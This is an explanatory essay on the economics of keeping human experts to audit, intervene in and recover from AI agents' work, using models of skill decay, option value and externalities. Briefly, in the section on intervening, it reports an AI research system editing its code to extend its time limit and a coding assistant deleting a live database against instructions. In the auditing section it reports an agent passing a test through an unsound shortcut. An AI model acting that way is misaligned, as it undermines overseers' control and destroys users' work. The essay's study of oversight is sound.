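# Pricing human oversight capacity when firms replace expert labor with AI agents

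## What does a firm still need human experts for once AI agents do the work?

Human oversight capacity is the stock of people with the skill, time, authority and access to audit AI work, intervene in it and recover from its failures. Its value now matters in practice because firms are handing expert work to AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing software or settling insurance claims. When an agent does the work faster and more cheaply than staff did, a firm saves money by keeping fewer of them. How many it should keep is an economic question, but the answer depends heavily on psychology, engineering and law.

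Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. The share was 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai said that engineers now supervise autonomous digital teams, whereas they once prompted a model piece by piece. The figure covers only Google's new code, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out, and it does not show how closely anyone reads that code before approving it. Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Pichai no longer found the share worth measuring and Google was tracking productivity and quality.

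Firms need engineers for more than approving code. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) starts from the same case and finds that an engineer must still do the work unaided when the code is wrong or insecure, when the request is unlike anything in the model's training data, or when the assistant is down. Similarly, Waymo's driverless cars complete their rides without a driver, but contact a remote specialist for guidance when a stretch of road is ambiguous.

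### Auditing, intervening and recovering

Auditing means checking whether an agent's finished work is right, which can take expertise even when the answer looks fine. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the result fell within tolerance and passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps, and they recognized it because they knew how to do the analysis. They also had an answer key, which a firm doing new work usually lacks.

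Intervening means pausing, redirecting or stopping an agent while it runs. When the software company Sakana AI tested a system for automated research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who sees this in time can easily stop it. Some actions can't be corrected afterwards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

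Recovery means restoring correct service after a failure, including doing the work by hand in the meantime. It can require far more people than the other two jobs. A handful of good auditors can sample the output of an agent that does the work of two hundred people, but they are too few to take over when it stops. A firm that can close for a day without much harm needs little recovery capacity, while a payment network or a hospital needs a lot.

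Since the jobs differ, a count of "people in oversight" can hide a shortage in one of them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example from academic peer review. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent. Its list of reviewers more than doubled, which suggested that it had more checking capacity per paper. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent, so each had 14.1 submissions to handle instead of 11.6.

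### Skill, time, authority and access

An engineer who must approve an AI agent's changes to software that moves money between bank accounts needs skill, time, authority and access, and each is of little use without the others. Suppose one change rounds a fee the wrong way. An engineer without the skill cannot tell the faulty line from any other, and a skilled engineer with only a minute may never reach it. Given an afternoon but no authority to hold the release, the same engineer can report the error, but the change still ships on schedule. Access is easy to forget, but without the test records the engineer cannot confirm the suspicion, and without rights on the live system the engineer cannot reverse the change once it is running.

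Time is probably the easiest to skimp on, because the shortage does not show on an organization chart. Passi and Singh report a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about half an hour to read it, so a reviewer could read about sixteen such logs in an eight-hour day spent only on reading. A reviewer with 2,000 approvals to give in that day has about fourteen seconds for each, enough to read fewer than sixty words.

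Passi and Singh call this kind of oversight "nominal", and it adds nothing to the firm's capacity. People who face a stream of approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. European data-protection law already sets roughly the right standard. Regulators do not accept a token human review of an automated decision, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains; the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Nominal review may even do harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that such policies can give a false sense of security, and the reviewer can be blamed when something goes wrong.

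### A stock that runs down

A manager can supply three of the four ingredients quickly, by granting authority in a memo, having an administrator set up access, and shortening the queue to free up time. The fourth, skill, takes years to build in most expert trades and fades when people stop using it. Oversight capacity should therefore be treated as a stock that a firm has to build and maintain, instead of as an expense it can take on when needed.

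Gan and Gan give the bookkeeping. Write K for capacity and d for the share of it that people lose each period through lack of practice:

K next period = (1 − d) × K this period + practice and training that has newly taken effect

The main difficulty is timing, because training begun today adds capacity only later. Suppose, for example, that capacity shrinks by 10 percent a period and new training takes four periods to count. An organization that must never fall below a capacity of 1 then has to start with 1.372, because three periods of loss will reduce that to 1 before the new training counts. A promise to retrain people after a failure therefore comes too late to help during that failure.

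The inflow also has a weakness. People have mostly learned to judge expert work by doing the routine version of it, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating this work destroys "the training ground for future verifiers". The World Economic Forum article asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none loses the ability to recognize a deliberately omitted clause. Gan and Gan are less pessimistic, suggesting that simulations or deliberate periods of unaided diagnosis might replace the lost practice. A firm could then keep the skill without keeping every task that used to teach it. Whether these substitutes work has to be tested task by task.

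### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why good automation is hard on its supervisors, drawing on industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires practiced skills and a working knowledge of the process. Both fade without use, and the knowledge comes only from acting on the process and seeing what happens, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching may now be inexperienced. Takeovers are also likely to involve abnormal cases that need more skill than average. And the operator has to step in without a feel for what the process is doing, which people who ran plants by hand got by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their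 shift.

Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. When a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot redo those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors will not have.

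Bainbridge's short theoretical paper is about control rooms, and not all of it applies to office work. Much of it concerns operators with seconds or minutes to act. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, which suggests that unhurried auditing should suffer less than intervening in a running process. The point that people lose knowledge they don't use applies to both tasks, and researchers have since measured losses of unaided skill among doctors and programmers who work with AI.

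Gan and Gan model this irony with an organization that relies on an automated checker and decides how much human practice to pay for. The better the checker's information, the less an extra unit of human skill is worth while the checker works, so the organization pays for less practice. With the weakest checker in their illustration, people and checker together catch 86.8 percent of errors, and people alone catch 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With the best checker, the joint figure rises to 99.3 percent, but the organization maintains no routine practice, and people alone catch 21.5 percent at the first failure. These figures come from chosen parameters and describe no real firm. The model shows that an organization can lose skill without laziness or overconfidence, because its managers foresee the loss and accept it.

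### Capability and reliability

Improvements in AI capability and reliability affect the need for people differently. Singh and colleagues define capability as how good a system's output is when it functions, and reliability as the probability that it functions. If only capability improves, people have to take over just as often, but they are less able to match the system's output. If reliability improves, people take over less often, which makes a reserve of experts less valuable but also gives them fewer chances to practice. In their model, skill can grow fastest at moderate reliability, because workers have nothing to stay ready for if a system never fails and little reason to use one that fails constantly. By these definitions, a wrong answer from a running system is a capability problem that calls for an auditor, while an outage is a reliability problem that calls for recovery.

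Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" more broadly, to cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with disturbances, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and makes only mild errors when it fails. Two agents that each get nine tasks in ten right can still need very different staffs. A firm can send a person the tasks one agent gets wrong if they are always of the same recognizable kind, but somebody has to check everything if the other agent fails at random. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and reported in 2026 that large gains in accuracy over 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in reliability. Rising accuracy scores are therefore the wrong measure for deciding how many staff to cut.

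### When a small staff is a market failure

Firms may still be keeping enough experts, because experts are expensive and some failures cost less than the people who would prevent them. Gan and Gan's organization with the best checker bears the full harm of its errors, yet it lets its reserve of skill shrink because that minimizes total costs. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any outage would raise those costs by about 15 percent, though someone might want that protection anyway.

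The case for a correction starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one deciding. Suppose that one more engineer would cost a software company $200,000 a year and save it $150,000 in expected losses from bad code. The company rightly declines to hire. If the engineer would also save the company's customers $100,000 in losses that they can't recover from the company, the total benefit is $250,000, and the hire is worth making for society as a whole. Economists call this underinvestment, because the company spends less than it would if it counted everyone's gains and losses. If the customers would save only $20,000, the total benefit would be $170,000, and the company's refusal would be right for society too, even though some of the harm would still fall on outsiders.

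The share of harm that a firm bears can strongly affect how much it invests in human skill. In one version of Gan and Gan's model, where the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, a firm that bears less than about 6 percent of the harm from missed errors invests nothing. When the interruptions are long, the threshold drops to about 3 percent. The firm may not capture all the benefits of its investment either. An engineer who stays in practice at one company's expense can take the skill to a competitor, so part of the return goes to the engineer or the next employer.

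Some of these effects change the firm's own profit. Customers leave, contracts impose penalties, courts award damages, and workers may accept lower pay for a job that teaches them something. There is a market failure only if, after counting these effects, one more expert is still worth more to society than to the firm, by enough to change how many experts the firm should keep.

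## What is a retained expert worth to the firm?

A retained expert is someone a firm keeps mainly to check AI work or take over from the AI. The expert's value to the firm is the losses they prevent, excluding any that would have fallen on others. Because no one knows when a failure will happen, the firm should use the expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. The firm should add another expert whenever doing so would reduce its expected loss by more than the expert costs.

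### The claims firm

A hypothetical firm uses AI agents to settle insurance claims. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a serious failure, such as a fault that makes the agents underpay thousands of claims before anyone notices. With no experts on staff, the failure would cause a total loss of $30 million. One expert can stop the agents and trace the fault, which cuts the loss to $20 million. Additional experts can settle urgent claims by hand while the agents are down, though each one reduces the loss by less than the one before. An expert costs $200,000 a year. The firm bears 40 percent of any loss, through penalties, legal costs and lost customers, and policyholders and others bear the rest.

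| Experts kept | Total loss in a failure | Firm's expected loss per year | Cost of experts | Firm's total yearly cost | Expected loss the last expert prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30m | $1.20m | $0 | $1.20m | n/a |
| 1 | $20m | $0.80m | $0.20m | $1.00m | $0.40m |
| 2 | $14m | $0.56m | $0.40m | $0.96m | $0.24m |
| 3 | $10m | $0.40m | $0.60m | $1.00m | $0.16m |
| 4 | $7.5m | $0.30m | $0.80m | $1.10m | $0.10m |
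| 5 | $6m | $0.24m | $1.00m | $1.24m | $0.06m |

The firm keeps two experts because the second prevents $240,000 of expected loss for $200,000 in pay, while a third would prevent only $160,000. Including losses to people outside the firm would justify keeping more. Even two may be hard to defend inside the firm, because in nine years out of ten they have no serious failure to deal with, and a manager who looks at the accounts for one of those years sees $400,000 of pay and no apparent benefit.

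The number of experts worth keeping is sensitive to the failure rate. Two is right only if the yearly chance of a failure is between about 8.3 and 12.5 percent. Below 5 percent the firm should keep none, and above 20 percent it should keep at least four. A firm that has run its agents for only a year or two can hardly know the rate of rare failures that precisely.

The table is also based on the assumption that experts limit the damage from a failure but don't make one less likely. This describes recovery work better than auditing. Suppose that a third expert's audits also cut the chance of a failure from 10 to 9 percent. The firm's expected loss would then fall from $560,000 to $360,000, a saving exactly equal to the third expert's cost. A firm that values its experts only for recovering from failures will therefore keep too few auditors.

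A firm deciding how many experts to retain can safely stop at the first one who costs more than they save only if each expert adds less than the one before. Suppose it takes at least three people to settle claims by hand at any useful speed. The first two might then prevent almost no losses, and a firm that evaluated experts one at a time would stop before reaching the third. In that case, the firm has to compare the costs and savings of whole teams.

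### Dismissal is hard to reverse

So far we have assumed that the firm can change its staff every year at no cost. But a dismissed expert leaves with years of knowledge of the firm's claims and systems, and the firm has to recruit and train a replacement. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that the costs of hiring, training and firing help make a business decision partly irreversible. He shows that when a firm can delay an irreversible decision, the usual rule of acting whenever the benefits, with later ones discounted, exceed the costs fails.

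His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today is worth $300 after costs, so under the usual rule the firm would build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The $86 difference is the value of being able to wait. Economists call it an option value because the firm's choice resembles a financial option, which is a right to buy without an obligation to. An earlier paper, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), derived a formula for the value of the option to invest and found in simulations that this value can be significant.

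In 1994, Dixit and Pindyck extended the reasoning to any decision that is irreversible, has an uncertain outcome and can be delayed, as *Metis AI* (2026) explains. Dismissing an expert because AI agents seem reliable meets all three conditions.

Suppose the claims firm has three experts and is deciding whether to let one go. If the agents have a 10 percent yearly chance of a serious failure, the third expert costs $40,000 a year more than he or she saves. But suppose the 10 percent is an average of two possibilities the firm thinks equally likely, a 2 percent chance and an 18 percent chance, and a year of testing will show which is right. At 18 percent, the third expert prevents $288,000 of expected loss a year, $88,000 more than the cost. At 2 percent, the firm should let that person go.

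Suppose it takes two years to replace a dismissed expert. Dismissing the third expert now saves the firm $40,000 this year, but there is an even chance that the tests bring bad news and the firm then spends two years without an expert it needs, at a loss of $88,000 a year. Discounted at 10 percent, the expected loss is about $76,000 today. The firm should therefore keep the third expert until the test results are in, even though that person is on average worth less than they cost. If replacement took only one year, keeping and dismissing would be equally good, and if the firm could rehire at once, it should dismiss now.

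The spread of possible failure rates matters as much as the length of the delay. If the two possible rates are 5 and 15 percent instead of 2 and 18, the average is the same, but the risk from a two-year delay costs only about $35,000, so dismissal is the better choice. A firm therefore has more reason to keep its experts for a while when it is less certain how often its agents fail.

That is a reason to delay some cuts, but not to keep everyone. *Metis AI* concludes that irreversible choices demand "a substantially elevated threshold for action", but how much higher the threshold should be depends on the costs and payoffs. In Pindyck's example, if the factory cost less than $642, building at once would be right, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the value of the information. A claims firm whose rivals are already cutting prices may also lose too much by waiting. Hiring and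 training are sunk costs too, so a firm that has dismissed its experts has the same reason to delay rehiring until it is sure it needs them.

The claims firm's third expert is worth keeping because the AI may prove riskier than it looks and switching back takes two years. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) assumes that a person's costs are fixed and switching costs are negligible. Under those assumptions, it proves that once an AI agent becomes cheaper than a person, after allowing for risk, a firm that minimizes its costs never goes back to the person, which seems to leave no room for option value. The paper notes that greater AI risk, new regulation or real switching costs could each reverse this conclusion.

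### Why an informed manager may accept skill loss

Keeping people on the payroll does not keep them in practice. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who decides how much a worker uses AI and knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose as a result. Let S be the worker's skill and u the intensity of AI use, from 0 for none to 1 for full automation. The worker's output is:

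output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first term is what the worker produces unaided. In the second, α is the part of the tool's contribution that does not depend on the worker's skill, β measures how much more the tool yields in skilled hands, and γ makes each further bit of use less productive. Skill follows its own equation:

yearly change in S = κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S]

Here S̄ is the skill the worker would reach with full practice, and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If u stays at one-third, skill settles at two-thirds of S̄. The manager chooses u over time to maximize total future output, discounted at a rate δ per year, so a higher δ gives future output less weight.

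Caosun and Aral's illustrations use S̄ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.15. With those values and a tool with α = 0.85 and β = 1, the best level of use is one-third. Output rises from 1 to 1.27 on the first day, because the worker has the tool and still has all the old skill. As the skill declines, output falls, dropping below the no-AI level of 1 after a little more than five years and eventually settling at 0.93. The discounted total is still higher with the tool, at 10.17 against 10 without AI, because the gains arrive early and the losses late. At these values, any tool with α between 0.75 and 1.15 is worth adopting even though it lowers output in the long run.

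Caosun and Aral call this outcome "steady-state loss", and it is their first main result. As in Gan and Gan's model, nobody has made a mistake, so warning managers about skill erosion will not prevent it. There is also no market failure as long as the person who chooses bears the consequences.

The second result is that managers with short tenures automate more than is good for the worker. Caosun and Aral represent a manager with a three-year tenure by a discount rate of 0.33 and a worker planning a ten-year career by a rate of 0.10. If the three-year manager has the tool in the example, the manager's best choice rises from one-third to full automation. Output starts at 1.70 and falls towards 0.70 as the worker's skill disappears. At the worker's discount rate, total output is 9.5, compared with 10 without AI. This loss is the "augmentation trap" of the paper's title. The model measures the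 worker's welfare by output, which is a simplification because wages don't track output exactly. Caosun and Aral's own example is milder. Their short-tenured manager sets AI use at 0.26 where the worker would choose 0.14, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

Long-term shareholders can fall into the trap too. An owner who plans as far ahead as the worker would also prefer 10.17 to 9.5, so part of the skill loss at firms with short-tenured managers harms the firm itself. Owners can address this without regulators. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' pay to how their staff's skills develop over several years, much as vesting schedules already tie pay to later share prices.

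A patient manager can also leave workers worse off if their skill has value that the firm does not receive, such as when they use it in side projects or to get a better job elsewhere. In the example, the patient manager's choice of one-third leaves the worker worse off than having no AI once this outside value exceeds about 7 percent of what the skill produces on the job.

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never breaks down, so skill earns a return only through everyday output. This leaves out the main reason for keeping a retained expert. For the claims firm, an expert's skill matters most in the one year in ten when the agents fail. Caosun and Aral prove that any extra value on skill lowers the best level of AI use, so a firm that counted the damage a practiced expert can prevent during a failure would use less AI and lose less skill than the firm in the model.

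Their third result is that the same tool can permanently divide a workforce if it depends little on the user's skill (β well below 1). Novices then gain the most from the tool and use it heavily, which erodes their skill and makes them rely on it more. Experienced workers gain little, use it sparingly and keep improving. In one illustration, where full skill is 5, everyone who starts below about 1.67 eventually loses all skill, and everyone who starts above it reaches 5. A less patient manager raises this dividing line, so a small change in the manager's incentives can leave a worker who started just above it with no skill instead of full skill. Such a firm could have excellent auditors today but nobody to succeed them.

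Some of these results depend on the chosen equations more than others. Caosun and Aral prove for a broad class of production and skill functions that a little AI use lowers long-run output whenever its immediate gain is smaller than the eventual loss from reduced skill. Whether a manager will still adopt the tool depends on the discount rate. The exact levels of use and the conditions under which a workforce splits come from the equations above. All the results assume that using AI reduces skill on balance, so the model would not fit a claims expert who learns from the agents' reasoning or gets better at spotting their errors.

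In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) replicated the April 2026 version of the model, which Caosun and Aral have since revised, and extended it to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the baseline, lost expertise does not reduce the firm's output until 2032, when the firm begins to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI does not cover shrinks much more, by 41 to 79 percent over the same period. The dates are uncertain because they depend on how quickly AI absorbs experts' unwritten know-how, which Catrinescu had no measured rate for. But the order of events makes sense, and it means that a firm that watches its output will see nothing wrong for years while it is losing the people who could take over.

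### When nobody plans the skill loss

In many firms nobody sets the level of AI use at all. People try the agents, see that the results are good, and hand over a little more each month. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this drift. Skill, written θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. The share of tasks that the person delegates is p, the AI's skill is A, Δ is the strength of forgetting, and k is how quickly reliance responds to results:

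change in θ = θ × (1 − θ) × [(1 − p) × (1 − θ) − Δ × p × θ]

change in p = k × p × (1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²]

In the skill equation, a person gains skill by doing tasks unaided and loses it by delegating them. In the reliance equation, the person's expected error is (1 − θ)² and the AI's is (1 − A)². People therefore delegate more whenever the AI has been doing better than they have, and nobody in the model considers future consequences.

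If a firm fixes the share of delegated work, the model has a single outcome. With Δ = 2 and one-third of tasks delegated, for instance, skill settles at 0.5 wherever it started. If reliance instead changes with results, people end up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and total delegation, depending on their starting skill and reliance. Take an AI with a skill of 0.5 and a person who starts with the same skill. The person eventually reaches full skill if he or she starts by delegating less than a third of the work, and becomes completely dependent on the AI if he or she starts above a third.

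Better AI makes the dependent outcome more likely. In that example, a person with a skill of 0.8 can safely delegate a fifth of the work to the AI. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the most this person can safely delegate falls to about 11 percent, and delegating a fifth now leads to the loss of all skill. A claims firm could therefore keep the same experts and working habits and still lose the experts' skill because its supplier released a better agent.

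Caosun and Aral's workforce also splits in two, but only if the tool substitutes strongly for skill, and their trap arises only if a manager's interests differ from the worker's. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the damage occurs without either condition because it comes from judging the AI by recent results. The remedy also differs, since changing a manager's bonus does little if no manager is choosing. It would help more to set a minimum share of unaided work, or to make delegation look less attractive than its immediate results suggest, which Huang and Vishnoi show moves the dividing line in favor of skill.

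The paper proves the two outcomes, the dividing line and the effect of better AI for the equations above. The proofs carry over exactly to an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, provided that people respond to its average error. The evidence for people with several skills, or for an AI that performs better in skilled hands, comes from simulation. The paper also proves that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI gains from it at first but eventually does worse than they would have without it. That proof assumes that a person who practices unaided approaches perfection and so eventually overtakes the AI, which may not be true of claims work. If agents settle routine claims better than any person could, the firm's everyday output never suffers when people lose skill, and the only reason to preserve that skill is that the agents will sometimes fail.

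The models differ most in how lost skill recovers, which strongly affects the value of keeping experts. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who returns to unaided practice regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years, however much was lost. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, learning nearly stops when skill is close to zero. They chose that form to keep skill within its limits and do not present it as a finding about people.

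Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that relearning is in fact slow because people need some skill to gain more. Their model also has two outcomes, and in simulations human capability collapses over a narrow range, averaging 0.59 when AI reaches 85 percent of expert performance and 0.16 at 90 percent. But they estimated the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observed decline. In aviation, 38 percent of pilots failed certain tasks, which they treated as a 38 percent loss of capability. A larger analysis of school mathematics scores in 15 countries uses internet access as a stand-in for delegation, so it provides little evidence about AI agents. This evidence is too weak to justify setting staff numbers by the 85 percent threshold.

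Still, being wrong about recovery would be costly for a firm. For the claims firm's third expert, the risk of dismissing too early was $76,000 when a replacement took two years. If the firm could never replace that expert, because nobody outside had kept the skill either, the risk would be $440,000, eleven times what the firm saves by dismissing the expert a year sooner.

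## Which costs of unchecked AI work fall on others?

The claims firm keeps two experts because it counts only the 40 percent of each loss that it bears. The yearly cost to society is the whole expected loss plus the experts' pay.

| Experts kept | Expected total loss per year | Cost of experts | Yearly cost to society | Yearly cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00m | $0 | $3.00m | $1.20m |
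| 1 | $2.00m | $0.20m | $2.20m | $1.00m |
| 2 | $1.40m | $0.40m | $1.80m | $0.96m |
| 3 | $1.00m | $0.60m | $1.60m | $1.00m |
| 4 | $0.75m | $0.80m | $1.55m | $1.10m |
| 5 | $0.60m | $1.00m | $1.60m | $1.24m |

Four experts are best for society, but the firm keeps two. Going from two to four would cost the firm $140,000 a year and save everyone else $390,000, so the firm's choice wastes $250,000 a year. Four remains the best number whenever the yearly chance of a failure is between 8 and about 13.3 percent, a range that includes every probability at which the firm keeps two.

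The firm would correctly hire the fourth expert if it bore at least 80 percent of the loss, because that expert prevents $250,000 of expected loss for $200,000 in pay. It would keep three experts if it bore between 50 and 80 percent of the loss, and none if it bore less than 20 percent.

These sums are right only if the $30 million is a net loss to society. When agents underpay a claim by $1,000, the firm gains what the policyholder loses, until it has to repay the money. The loss to society comes from the effects of the underpayment, such as a roof that leaks for another winter or the weeks both sides spend on the dispute.

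### Cheap work and costly checks

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, offers a general explanation of why firms might leave AI work unchecked. It ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives each task i two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is the scale of automation, which grows with computing power and accumulated knowledge. In the second equation, w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth about that task to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when verification costs less than its budget B, the most it is willing to pay for a check. This produces four zones:

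| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Agent costs more than a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A claim for a broken windshield probably belongs in the safe industrial zone, since an expert can compare the payment with the garage's invoice in a minute. A claim for a back injury may belong in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write a plausible assessment just as cheaply, but it may take years to find out whether the injured person recovers.

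In this model, the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people is w × K, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling K doubles that share until it reaches the maximum, but the share that firms can afford to check stays the same because K does not appear in the cost of verification. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that better monitoring tools could reveal errors sooner. AI checkers could also cut the cost, though they expect these to share the agents' blind spots. The prediction of a widening gap therefore depends on a forecast that checking will improve more slowly than agents do. The three also expect S to fall as agents take over junior work.

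The model's treatment of time is also debatable. It counts the whole wait for the outcome as a cost, on the grounds that somebody remains responsible until the truth is known. Yet an expert can often judge an injury file well in an hour. The model allows for this through S, since experienced people can foresee how a case will turn out, but they are also more expensive. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time for a check and triples the wage, each check costs 50% more.

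### How much unchecked work goes wrong

Catalini, Hui and Wu measure the resulting harm as:

X = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agents deployed

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agents' behavior matches what people intended. The verifiable share is how much of the agents' work the firm can afford to check. X is called the "Trojan Horse" externality because the faulty work looks fine when it arrives.

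Suppose a company deploys 1,000 agents with an alignment of 0.9 and can check half of their work. X is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, so 50 agents' worth of work is wrong and nobody catches it. If the company doubles its agents without adding checkers, it can check only a quarter of the work, and the harm triples to X = 0.1 × 0.75 × 2,000 = 150. To keep X at 50, the company would have to raise alignment to about 0.967.

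This formula is a definition, and some of its implications are hard to accept. It assumes that checkers catch every error in the work they check, which makes X too small. The model's equation for output also counts unchecked work as zero. In the example, 500 agents' worth of work goes unchecked, even though 450 of those agents do what people wanted. A correctly settled claim has some value even if no expert has looked at it, so the model overstates what society loses when firms skip checks.

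X also includes harm to the company itself, so it is not purely an externality. It corresponds to the claims firm's whole loss, not just the 60 percent that others bear.

### When firms do not pay for the harm

To find out how much a firm will check, Catalini, Hui and Wu take the number of agents as given and let the firm choose the verification budget that minimizes:

cost of verification + ℓ × X

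Here ℓ is the liability exposure, the amount the firm pays for each unit of X. In the example with 1,000 agents, suppose that each unit of X does $20,000 of harm a year, and that checking a share s of the work costs $2 million × s² because the firm starts with whatever is easiest to check. A firm that pays for all the harm then checks half of the work. If it pays for 40 percent of the harm, it checks a fifth, and if it pays for none, it checks nothing.

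The paper's main result about deployment is that as firms' liability exposure approaches zero, they cut spending on verification to its minimum and use agents for work that nobody can afford to check. Similarly, the claims firm keeps no experts when it bears less than 20 percent of a loss.

However, the calculation above leaves out revenue, which is part of the firm's full profit equation and also depends on how much work the firm verifies. Suppose customers would pay the company $1 million more a year if it checked everything, and a proportional share of that if it checked only some of the work. It would then check a quarter of the work even with no liability. Verification falls to the minimum only if customers pay the same for checked and unchecked work. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that customers cannot tell the difference, but they do not derive this from the model, and they describe this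 part of the paper as a sketch.

They argue that firms also check too little because other firms share the benefit of what the checks reveal. If the claims firm finds out why its agents misread a certain policy clause, every insurer that uses the same agents could benefit, but the firm gets nothing for telling them. This problem would remain even if every firm paid for all the harm it caused. Their equation uses a single fraction for both problems, so it cannot show how much liability alone would achieve.

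A company can check too little of its agents' work without having too many agents. In the example, if the company adds enough checkers to keep checking half the work, one more agent causes expected harm of $1,000 a year. Society gains from deploying that agent if its useful work is worth more than $1,000 a year.

### Hidden and delayed harm

In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that Catalini describes unverified work as technical debt that will eventually come due. His example is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand. The paper adds the example of Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model had systematically overvalued houses. The harm was hidden, but Zillow had bought those houses, so much of the loss was its own and not an externality.

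A firm that is certain to exist in five years, and certain to pay for a loss that appears then, will take that loss into account, so delay alone does not shift the cost to others. The cost shifts if the firm may have closed by then or if nobody can trace the harm back to it. In claims work, everyone notices an outage at once, but an underpaid policyholder may never learn that they were owed more. The premise that harm stays hidden therefore fits missed errors, which auditors exist to catch, much better than outages.

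### Can customers recognize checked work?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of bad used cars, or "lemons", to show how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose insurers hire outside firms to settle claims. The insurers value a checked settlement at $100 and an unchecked one at $60, because unchecked settlements cause more trouble later. A checked settlement costs $85 to produce and an unchecked one $50. If firms check half of all settlements and insurers can't tell which half, the insurers will pay no more than $80 for each. Firms that check lose at least $5 per settlement, so they stop checking or leave the market, and the price falls to $60. Checked work disappears, although each checked settlement would have been worth $15 more than it cost to produce, compared with $10 for an unchecked one.

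Claims firms have more reason to offer poor quality than Akerlof's sellers, who could not change the quality of the cars they owned. A claims firm can choose whether to check each settlement, and if checked and unchecked settlements sell at the same price, it makes $35 more on each one it doesn't check.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) extends the argument to agents that hire other agents. In its hypothetical example, an agent preparing a contract review asks another agent, found in a public directory, to summarize the clauses about who must compensate whom. The second agent runs on a cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses the parties. The first agent puts the summary into the final document without noticing the error. The example shows how a buyer could fail to judge quality even after receiving the work.

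Sellers of good work could respond by proving its quality. If proof were free and reliable, the best firms would publish their audit results, the next best would follow, and buyers would assume the worst of any firm that stayed silent. But Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI* that sellers often publish favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones.

In one experiment, participants completed ten rounds of each of three tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to an AI system from a pool that included some low-quality systems, or "lemons." Without information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little from experience. When the researchers revealed each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, participants chose better systems, and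 the improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time.

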